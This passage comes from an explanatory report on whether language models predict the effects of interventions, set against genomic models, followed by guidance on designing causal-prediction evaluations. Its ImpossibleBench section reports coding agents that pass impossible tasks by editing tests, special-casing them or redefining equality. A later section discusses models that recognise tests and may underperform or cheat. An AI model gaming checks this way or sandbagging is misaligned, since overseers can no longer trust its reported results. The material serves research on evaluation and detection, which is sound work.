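A model that relied on this association would get the sign of the drug's effect wrong. If severity is the only common cause, the recovery rate would be 70% with everyone taking the drug and 60% with no one taking it. GPT-4 answered about 62% of CLadder's questions correctly, or about 70% with a prompt that led it through the steps of causal inference. Most of the questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would get about half right.

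Corr2Cause, by Jin, Liu and colleagues, tests whether language models can tell which causal claims follow from a list of correlations. Suppose A and B both correlate with C but not with each other, and there are no hidden factors. Then A and B must both be causes of C, because if C caused A, or A caused B through C, A and B would normally correlate too. If A and B do correlate, but only until one accounts for C, it no longer follows that A causes C, because C could be the cause of both. Most of the 17 models did little better than guessing. Further training on such questions helped a lot, but performance fell again when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

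Neither set of scores applies to current models, but the result of the extra training is still informative because the retrained DNA models also predicted well for familiar genes and failed at new ones.

*Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (Hüyük, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes scores that balance accuracy on factual and counterfactual questions, because factual questions alone give an incomplete view of a model's reasoning.

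### Causal parrots and what text can teach

A model can correctly answer that smoking causes cancer because it has read that sentence many times. Some researchers therefore call language models "causal parrots". On this view, a right answer shows that the model has learned only correlations in what people write about causes. Willig and colleagues concluded that nobody should expect such models to generalise to new causal questions.

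Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, dispute that conclusion. They point out that people who read about an experiment in a scientific paper still learn the result of an intervention, and the same is true for a model that reads it. Text on the internet includes many accounts of people changing something, seeing what happened and explaining why, from journal articles to descriptions of debugging.

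To test whether such records are enough, the researchers built a small world of five variables, A to E, with causal links that changed in every episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make one variable as large as possible. A network learned only by imitating records of the expert. In those records, changing D never affected E. They then put the network in worlds where D strongly influenced E and let it run its own experiments.

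The network found the new link and used it, earning close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simpler ones, such as following correlations or repeating whichever action had produced the highest value. In a follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues found that the network couldn't succeed in the new world by observing without intervening. Training on the records had therefore given the network a method for discovering causes, which it could apply to a link that never appeared in them.

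Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text, played a word game in which it had to find out whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward by changing objects and observing the results. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two features. Chinchilla could solve games in which the third feature was the answer, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

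These results refute the general claim that a system trained on passive records can only repeat the causal links in them. They don't show how much causal knowledge a model gains from ordinary text. The artificial worlds had at most ten variables and no feedback loops, and the expert's experiments were nearly ideal. Real text mixes good experiments with confounded studies, guesses and false claims, and a model may learn all of them.

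Recall probably explains many correct answers about well-known causes, but it is a poor explanation when the model has to find a new link by experiment. Whether the "parrot" charge is accurate therefore depends on the question as well as the model.

### Coding tasks with no honest solution

An agent that can act and see the results may also find ways to score well without doing the task. Programmers usually check code with unit tests, short programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected result. Many coding benchmarks count a task as solved if its unit tests pass.

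In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took tasks from two such benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong. For example, a task might ask for a function that counts certain numbers, where the correct count is 2 but the altered test requires 3. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different results from the same code. The researchers told the agents to follow the written instructions and not to modify the tests, so an agent can pass only by breaking the instructions, and the ideal pass rate is 0%.

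A language model wrote the altered tests. For SWE-bench, which consists of repairs to large software projects, the researchers discarded any task whose altered tests passed with the original correct repair or without any repair. They couldn't run this check on LiveCodeBench, which consists of self-contained programming problems, because it has no standard solutions.

The pass rates for GPT-5 varied enormously with the conditions.

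| Tasks | Conditions | GPT-5's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one-off | strict instructions | 76% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | looser instructions | 66% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | strict instructions | 54% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | strict instructions and the option to stop and ask for a human | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench, one-off | strict instructions | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | looser instructions | 92% |
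| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | strict instructions | 1% |

Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded. Hiding the tests reduced the pass rate to nearly zero but also made the agents worse at the original tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but not from using the other tricks.

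GPT-5's 76% pass rate on impossible tasks shows that a pass alone can't establish that the code does what the instructions ask. It doesn't mean that 76% of GPT-5's passes on ordinary tasks are fraudulent, because those tasks can be solved honestly.

This failure differs from the one in genomics. Enformer gets the direction of a variant's effect wrong because it has not learned the effect, and no instruction would fix that. GPT-5's rate of exploiting flawed tests fell from 92% to 1% when the researchers told it to stop and report them, so it was often able to detect the conflict. An agent that redefines equality to pass a test has also correctly predicted what its edit will do. It has a fairly good model of what causes a high score but uses it for the wrong purpose. In both cases, the score doesn't show whether the model succeeded or took a shortcut.

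Developers have since adopted similar tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the company has extended its alignment testing to impossible tasks, among others.

### Proofs and experiments

In 2026, AI systems proved long-open mathematical problems, with proofs that a computer could check step by step. This is strong evidence that models do more than retrieve familiar answers, because there was no proof to copy and the checker rejects arguments that merely sound right. But a theorem follows from definitions and axioms, so proving one requires no knowledge of how a drug affects a patient or how a tax affects an economy. Mathematicians can also check each attempt quickly and reliably, which doctors and economists can't do.

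*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a more direct test. It measured how well models choose experiments and interpret the results on eight machine learning research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test described each experiment in writing, and a separate coding agent, the same for every participant, ran it and reported the results. Human experts worked under the same conditions. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI processor.

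The researchers compared how much processor time each participant needed to reach the same score. Their standard was the best human attempt on each problem, from a pool of 24 experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight problems, but restricting the comparison to the other seven barely changed the result. Its attempts cost about $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

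A system that relied only on associations from its training text would be unlikely to do this well, because the problems were new and each round of work required deciding what to change and inferring what the change had done. Agents could also have raised their scores by cheating, as in *ImpossibleBench*. Jaffe and Sherburn used an auditing agent to check for this, and it flagged none of the final submissions from the current frontier models. The auditing agent ran on Opus 5.5, so the best-performing model was checking its own attempts. The researchers reviewed by hand everything the auditing agent flagged, but that wouldn't catch violations it had missed.

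One part of the study is especially similar to the test that DNA models fail. The researchers gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the earlier experiments from the same attempt and their results, and asked them to predict each experiment's score. They measured the average error relative to how much scores had been changing during the attempt. Predicting no change from the last score gave an error of 0.61, and random variation in training would leave even a perfect predictor with an error of at least 0.21. The best models closed about half of the gap between these two figures.

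Current models can therefore predict a fair amount about the effects of untried changes, but far from everything. The measure covers only the size of the error, not how often a model expected an improvement when the change made things worse, which would correspond to a sign error in genomics.

Models were also worse than experts at judging whether a result was real. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human participants first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it could mistake chance variation for a real effect.

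No submission from the models or the experts contained a component that was new to the literature. Most of the experts' submissions combined known methods, as did most submissions from model attempts that were at least half as efficient as the expert standard. Less efficient attempts mostly followed existing recipes. The lack of new components limits what the study can show about original research, but the models did not fall short of these experts in this respect.

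The problems are also unusually well suited to experiments. A trial takes hours, the score is precise, and the researcher can change one thing at a time. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts'. With only four problems, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts had not faced the harder version. Still, research on people or economies usually lacks both a clear score and the chance to repeat a trial.

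Judging a research plan without running it seems to be harder for models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% agreement between humans. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), models proposed research based on papers published up to 2025. Their proposals matched the broad directions researchers took in 2026 but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

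Both benchmarks use human choices as the standard, but researchers can be wrong about which ideas will work, so a model could disagree with them and be right. *TasteVal* avoids this problem by scoring the outcomes of experiments. Still, the contrast suggests that much of the models' strength comes from being able to try something and see the result.

### How far the comparison with genomics holds

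A DNA model trained on the reference genome is trained without data on the results of edits, and Bareinboim and colleagues proved that observations alone generally can't determine what an intervention would do. Their theorem doesn't apply in the same way to language models, because the text used to train them includes reports of the results of interventions. This is the biggest difference between the two cases, so Enformer's failures are no reason to expect frontier models to fail at causal questions in general.

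Agents also have the advantage of being able to test their guesses. If a coding agent makes a change to fix a bug and the program still crashes, it can try something else. Enformer can't test its prediction for *GSTM3* in a cell and correct the sign. Even an agent with poor initial guesses about causes can do well if trials are easy to run and the feedback is accurate.

Ordinary scores are also more informative for language models than for DNA models. Wu and colleagues found that language models with higher scores on the usual tasks tended to do better on the altered ones too. A high cross-gene score was almost no help in predicting whether a DNA model could rank individuals.

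But access to interventions doesn't guarantee that a model learns general rules from them. Adding reporter-assay data when retraining Enformer didn't improve its predictions, whereas training on measured edits produced rules for RNA splicing that worked at new genes. Similarly, what a language model learns from reports of experiments could generalize in some subjects but not others.

The reports are also a biased sample, because they cover interventions somebody carried out and thought worth describing. Many questions people ask a model are about changes nobody has tried. The model's answer then has to come from general principles or from associations between texts, and it may read equally well either way.

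Pooled scores hide this problem in both fields. In a hypothetical benchmark, 2% of the questions are about interventions whose effects run against the usual association. A model that gets all of those backwards but answers 97% of the other questions correctly scores 95% overall, the same as a model that gets 95% of both kinds right. The same arithmetic applies to a DNA model whose overall score barely changes when all its predictions about individuals are reversed.

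Language models, like genomic models, are also asked to predict the effects of changes that no one has tested. Geneticists can check their models against thousands of people's genomes and reporter assays. For a proposed law, a merger or an unusual combination of treatments, there may be no measured effect to check against, and the evidence from mathematics, coding and machine learning experiments comes from areas where a model can quickly get feedback on its errors. The genomic comparison is therefore weakest for an agent that can run its own trials, and strongest for a model that gives a single piece of advice about a new intervention and gets no feedback on the result.

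## How to design evaluations that expose the failure

Before relying on a model for advice about an untried change, people need to know how well it predicts the effects of changes. An evaluation of this needs several parts, because each part catches only some failures.

Suppose a software company wants a model that predicts whether an edit will break a program's tests. The company has equal numbers of edits from 100 repositories, one per project. In 50 repositories the code is fragile and 90% of edits fail the tests, while in the other 50 only 10% fail. The example is convenient because anyone can find out what an edit does by running the tests.

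### Name the change that matters in use

The company might use the model to identify fragile repositories that need more reviewers, or to predict what each of two edits to the same program does so that a programmer can choose between them. The same edits can test both abilities, but each needs its own score, just as geneticists need one score across genes and another across people.

Construct validity is how well a test score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts. Only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. One of the paper's examples is a benchmark that reuses an exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score wouldn't predict how well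 a model performs on larger numbers.

A benchmark's name can also be misleading. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models. One accuracy score from BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure social bias, ranked the models more like reasoning benchmarks did than like other bias benchmarks did. In a typical BBQ question, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model might get this wrong through prejudice or through careless reasoning.

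Desai and colleagues also found that two benchmarks with the same answer format tended to rank models similarly. In a joint analysis, a shared format had about twice the weight of a shared concept (0.275 against 0.138). Such correlations don't establish a cause, and general ability may drive many of them. They are still an easy way to check whether a new test may be measuring something other than the intended concept, and a reason to ask about the same change in more than one format.

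Naming the change exposes a mismatch between the test and its use before anyone runs a model, but it can't expose a shortcut. A company could ask the right question about edits and still collect a test set that a model can pass by recognising the repository.

### Score within groups as well as across them

A model that uses only the repository would predict that every edit to a fragile repository fails and every other edit passes, and it would be right 90% of the time. To test whether the model can tell edits apart, the company can give it one failing and one passing edit from the same repository and ask which one fails. The model would have to guess, so it would score 50%.

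Now suppose that a better model also uses a clue from the edit itself, and that the clue is right 80% of the time. In fragile code, the odds that an edit fails are nine to one. A clue that the edit will pass is four times as common among passing edits as among failing ones, so it lowers those odds to 2.25 to one, and failure is still the best guess. Because the clue never changes a prediction, the better model's accuracy is also 90%, and so is that of a model that interprets every clue backwards.

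| What the model uses | Accuracy over all edits | Pooled ranking score (auROC) | Same-repository pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository only | 90% | 0.90 | 50% |
| Repository and clue | 90% | 0.95 | 80% |
| Repository and clue, read backwards | 90% | 0.85 | 20% |

The pooled ranking score compares random failing edits with random passing ones. It separates the three models only slightly, because most of those pairs come from different kinds of repository. Variance between genes obscured the differences between people in the same way.

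Averaging scores over different kinds of task can also hide a model's strengths in particular categories. *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) compared 40 genomic models on 100 classification tasks in 13 categories by training a simple classifier on each unchanged model's numerical summaries of DNA. Enformer ranked in the middle overall but came first in three categories: transcription factor binding, enhancers and regulatory elements. When the classifiers had only about ten labelled examples per task, the top model changed in 8 of the 13 categories, although some of those changes rest on very low scores.

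Models with more weights tended to have higher average scores (rank correlation 0.573). But Evo-1, one of the largest models, was among the weakest in several categories. It was trained only on the DNA of simple organisms such as bacteria, and 12 of the 13 categories concern more complex organisms. Ledneva and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a model by category instead of by overall rank.

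But even a category score averages over very different sequences. None of the 13 categories tests the effects of variants, so Enformer could rank first in three of them despite its sign errors. Nagai and colleagues describe a similar problem in models that predict activity in many cell types at once, where features that all cell types share can dominate both the training loss and the overall score. They recommend separately scoring the DNA regions whose activity differs between cell types.

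Scoring within groups detects a model that relies only on group membership, but it misses any shortcut that varies within a group. If failing edits are usually longer than passing ones, a model can beat 50% on same-repository pairs by always choosing the longer edit. The evaluator also has to know which groups matter, since edits may differ by author or date as well as by repository.

### Work out how many pairs the test needs

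With only a few pairs, a model that guesses could easily score 60%. The usual standard is a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a guessing model differs from 50% in either direction, and an 80% chance of detecting a model whose true score is 60%. The number of pairs required is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

The square roots measure how much a single answer varies if the true score is 50% or 60%. The multipliers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% in the standard. Detecting a smaller advantage takes many more pairs, about 783 to distinguish 55% from 50%.

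These numbers are correct only if the pairs are independent, but pairs from one repository may not be. They share code, tests and programmers' habits, so one unusual test suite may cause a model to get all of that repository's pairs wrong. Using an edit in more than one pair also makes those pairs dependent. A repository with 10 failing and 90 passing edits has 900 possible pairs, but at most 10 of them can be used without repeating an edit.

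If each repository supplies *m* pairs and results within a repository correlate at ρ, a standard correction estimates the equivalent number of independent pairs by dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With ρ at 0.2, 200 pairs drawn evenly from ten repositories are equivalent to about 42 independent pairs, while two pairs from each of 100 repositories are equivalent to about 167. The company should therefore take a few pairs from each of many repositories.

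In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the standard error on DROP, a benchmark that asks many questions about each passage of text, was three times as large once he accounted for questions that share a passage. He also recommends comparing two models question by question, because the same questions tend to be hard for both.

Language models can give different answers to the same question, which adds noise. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this noise from the noise due to the choice of questions, which repeated sampling does not reduce. Software such as *evalci* (2026) does these calculations, but Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmarks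 used any uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

### Score direction and size separately

An edit can fix failing tests as well as break passing ones, so the company can also ask whether the number of failures will rise or fall, and by how much. Suppose three edits break 10, 20 and 30 tests and a model predicts 1, 2 and 3. The predictions correlate perfectly with the measured effects but are ten times too small, so a plot of measured effects against predicted ones would have a slope of 10 instead of 1. Enformer similarly underestimated the effects of distant enhancers.

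A test of whether a model predicts the direction of an effect should include similar numbers of increases and decreases. If 95% of the edits in the test are harmful, a model that always predicts harm scores 95%. Evaluators should also score predictions of effect size separately for increases and decreases, because pooling them can hide poor predictions of size, as it did for AlphaGenome.

Edits with no effect need their own scoring rule, because a tiny predicted effect in either direction may be acceptable. Evaluators can decide in advance how close to zero a prediction must be to count as correct. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests of this kind to check whether a model's behaviour has changed. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any apparent change must be noise.

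Scoring the direction and size of an effect separately exposes sign errors and wrongly scaled effects, but it doesn't show why a model is right. If long edits break more tests than short ones, a model could get both roughly right from edit length alone.

### Use minimal pairs and scrambled controls

The evaluator can remove differences in length by making the two edits nearly identical. Suppose one edit renames a function and updates all 12 places that call it. The other makes the same change but updates only 11, missing a call that the tests run. The edits are almost the same length and touch the same files, but the second breaks the program.

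A model might still succeed by searching for leftover uses of the old name. As a control, a third edit updates all 12 calls but leaves the old name in a comment, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. A model that only searches for the name would wrongly predict failure. The scrambled promoters in the Mechanistic Invariance Test serve the same purpose.

Language researchers have used minimal pairs for decades. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to existing benchmarks. Experts, mostly the people who had built the benchmark, made small edits to test questions, and these edits usually changed the correct answer. The original question and its edited versions form a contrast set. The experts wrote the edits without looking at a model's mistakes, to avoid biasing the sets towards one model's weaknesses.

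The best models of the time did worse on the altered questions in all ten benchmarks. On DROP, the score fell from 79.9 to 54.2. Gardner and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every version right. A grammar-analysis program that found 95.7% of the links between words in a standard collection of sentences had a consistency of only 17.3% on sentences with an ambiguous phrase. It mostly ignored the last word in pairs such as "We ate spaghetti with forks" and "We ate spaghetti with meatballs".

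The researchers also tested themselves on four of the benchmarks. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, while the models' fell by 4.6 to 15.2, so harder questions don't explain the models' losses. The models are now obsolete, but comparing them with people is still a good way to check that an edited question is fair.

Consistency is sometimes too strict a measure. All three models in the code example would score zero, because each predicts the same outcome for every edit in a repository. Testing whether a model can identify which of two edits fails is more sensitive, and it shows that one model uses a helpful signal while another uses the same signal in the wrong direction.

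An evaluation also needs cases with a known result, to check that the test works. The impossible tasks in *ImpossibleBench* are one kind, since an honest agent should pass none of them. Another kind is the positive control, a case that any competent method should get right. Zhou and colleagues used CTCF and MAX, two transcription factors with clear motifs, as positive controls for methods that explain a model's predictions. The methods did well on CTCF, but with one of the DNA models their median overlap with the true MAX site was only 0.2 to 0.4. Since these explanations can fail on an easy case, they can't replace a test of what the model predicts after an edit.

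Minimal pairs and controls detect reliance on only the features the evaluator thought to hold constant, so a model can still use a feature that nobody considered. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets therefore have only "negative predictive power", meaning that failure shows the model has the wrong rule near that question, but success doesn't prove it has the right one.

### Hold out both units and contexts

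A model trained on a repository may have memorised what happens when someone edits a particular file, so the company should test it on new repositories. The company should also keep some kinds of edit out of the training data, such as changes to how a program handles dates, and test the model on them in the new repositories. Gene expression researchers similarly hold out genes and people, both separately and together. Bjerregaard and colleagues test predictions from personal DNA separately for places in the genome that were in the training data and those that were not.

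Nagai and colleagues distinguish three kinds of distribution shift, or ways that new cases can differ from the training data. Each has a close equivalent in code.

| Shift | What changes | Example in genomics | Example in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | The inputs, while the rules stay the same | A new variant or a redesigned enhancer | A new repository or an unusual edit |
| Label | The way of measuring the same thing | A reporter assay instead of a measurement in the natural genome | A different test suite for the same program |
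| Concept | The rules themselves | A cell type with different transcription factors | A new version of the programming language |

(In other branches of machine learning, "label shift" usually means a change in how common each answer is.)

What a low score means depends on what changed between the training and test data. If only the inputs have changed, the model probably hasn't learned a general rule. If the measurement has changed, the two measurements may simply disagree. If the rules have changed and nothing in the input indicates it, no model could do well. An evaluation that changes everything at once can't separate these explanations, so evaluations should first change one thing at a time.

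Holding out whole groups also does not guarantee that the test cases are new. Nagai and colleagues warn that similar DNA sequences can lie on different chromosomes, so a model may in effect have trained on part of a test chromosome. Code has the same problem because programmers copy functions between projects. Evaluators should keep near-duplicates on the same side of the split, as Enformer's developers did with human and mouse DNA.

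Testing on held-out repositories detects memorisation, but a shortcut can still work on them. The model might score 90% on these repositories by recognising the style of fragile code, yet be unable to predict the effect of an edit. Enformer's cross-gene scores on held-out genes have the same limitation. Held-out repositories are therefore useful mainly when the evaluation also includes pairs from within each repository.

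### Compare with a simple baseline and an estimated ceiling

Suppose a model scores 70% on same-repository pairs, and always choosing the longer edit scores 62%. Suppose also that some tests pass or fail unpredictably, so that the recorded answer is wrong for 5% of pairs and a perfect model would score 95%. The model has then closed (70 − 62) / (95 − 62), or about 24%, of the gap between the simple rule and a perfect model, even though 70% sounds much better than guessing.

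Baselines should include obvious shortcuts as well as guessing. In genomics, PrediXcan serves as the baseline, and heritability and measurement noise set the ceiling on accuracy. For code, evaluators can estimate the ceiling by running the same tests several times. Human experts are a useful comparison but not a ceiling, since a model may outperform them.

If another language model grades the answers, its errors also need measuring. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in its safety and ideology examples, because they ignored error from the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions, which collecting more answers doesn't remove.

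These comparisons can show that a good score is trivial to achieve or that a poor score can't be improved. They can't show that the model and the baseline share a non-causal method. For example, retrained expression models matched PrediXcan on genes seen in training largely by learning the same associations.

### Check whether equally accurate models disagree

Developers can train a model several times with different random seeds, or take several models with similar overall scores, and compare their predictions for the same edits. They don't need to know the correct answers to do this. Suppose two models each choose one edit from every pair, and their choices differ in 40% of pairs. Exactly one model is wrong each time they disagree, so their error rates add up to at least 40%, and at least one model is wrong on 20% or more of the pairs.

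Models that score equally well on unedited DNA can differ in how well they predict the effect of an edit. *DART-Eval* (2024) compared DNA language models, fine-tuned to predict how open DNA is, with ChromBPNet, a specialised network trained from scratch. The fine-tuned models matched ChromBPNet at predicting openness but did worse at predicting how variants change it. Testing only on unedited DNA would have given no reason to prefer ChromBPNet.

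Disagreement between models reveals an underspecified training procedure, but not errors that all the models share, such as the bias toward repetitive sequences in two DNA language models. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence if the models had different training data or objectives.

### Unnatural edits and unknown effects

A model may fail on an edited input because the input looks strange, not because it mispredicts the edit's effect. This is a serious problem for random edits. Nagai and colleagues also note that random DNA can drive expression in yeast but mostly does nothing in mammalian cells, so a mammalian test built from it would contain few effects to predict. They favour changes that resemble evolution's, such as deletions, inversions and rearrangements of existing sequence. The equivalent for code is to start from edits that programmers have made. If artificial edits are necessary,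 evaluators should include equally strange ones that have no effect, because a model that responds only to strangeness will treat both kinds alike.

For many important questions, nobody knows the true effect. The best option is to test the change on a small scale, ideally with random assignment, and compare the result with a prediction recorded beforehand. Where that is impossible, evaluators can use experiments that finished after the model's training data ended, although these will be a biased sample. If neither is possible, disagreement between models gives a lower limit on their errors but can't show that any of them is right. A good score in a field with known effects is then only indirect evidence of accuracy in the field being studied, and it becomes weaker the more the two fields differ.

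### Cost and leakage

Minimal pairs are often quick to write. For most of their benchmarks, Gardner and colleagues needed one to three minutes per altered question, though grammar analysis took 15. At one to three minutes each, 1,000 questions take 17 to 50 hours, and one new edit for each of 194 pairs would take about three to ten hours. Laboratory edits are far more expensive, and clinical trials more expensive still. When each answer is expensive, calculating the required sample size can prevent a study too small to detect anything, and spreading the budget over many groups gets more information from each answer.

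Test questions can also leak into training data, so a good score may reflect memorization. Bean and colleagues recommend checking for contamination, keeping some questions secret and adding a canary string, a unique marker that helps developers find the test in their data and remove it. Code has a further advantage because software can generate new edits and run the code's tests to get the answers. These edits may be less natural than the ones programmers make, so an evaluation should report results for both kinds.

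An agent with access to the repository could run the tests. If it will be able to run them in actual use, the evaluator should allow it, and the score then measures something useful. To learn how well the model predicts the effects of changes that nobody can try, the evaluator has to remove that access.

### Models that recognise a test

Frontier models can often tell an evaluation from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. The probability that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Newer models did better than older ones in the three commercial families, so current models may well do even better.

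The measurement depends on the comparison material. Every model rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, and the writer's identity accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they do so unprompted or act differently as a result.

Evidence is mixed on whether a model's reasoning about being tested affects its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing this reasoning changed how often a model acted covertly, and another in which such changes had at most small effects on answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned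 being tested that the results would not be reliable.

A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested is a smaller problem for tests of causal prediction than for tests of honesty, because knowing that a question is a test doesn't help the model work out which edit breaks the program. But the model could still deliberately underperform or look for a way to cheat. The best available approach is to build tests from real requests, report how recognisable they are alongside the scores, and check whether scores differ between cases the model recognises as tests and those it doesn't.

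### Training for the new score

Once developers care about the score on same-repository pairs, they will try to raise it. Bean and colleagues warn that repeatedly trying to improve on one popular benchmark can produce methods suited only to that benchmark, even if nobody trains on its questions. Better scoring can help a little. Using data from a public site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, Messing found that improved scoring designs reduced the room for gaming a benchmark by about 43%.

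Training on measured edits can be useful, as it was for RNA splicing, but it can be hard to tell whether a model has learned general rules or the habits of the test's writers. An evaluator can keep several kinds of edit secret, use each for a limited time and then replace it with another that requires the same knowledge. For example, if developers have trained on renamed functions, the next test could change the order of a function's inputs and leave one call unchanged. A model that has learned how calls depend on definitions should do about as well as before. A large drop would suggest that the model had learned something specific to renaming. Language models' scores on causal questions fell in a similar way when researchers renamed the variables.
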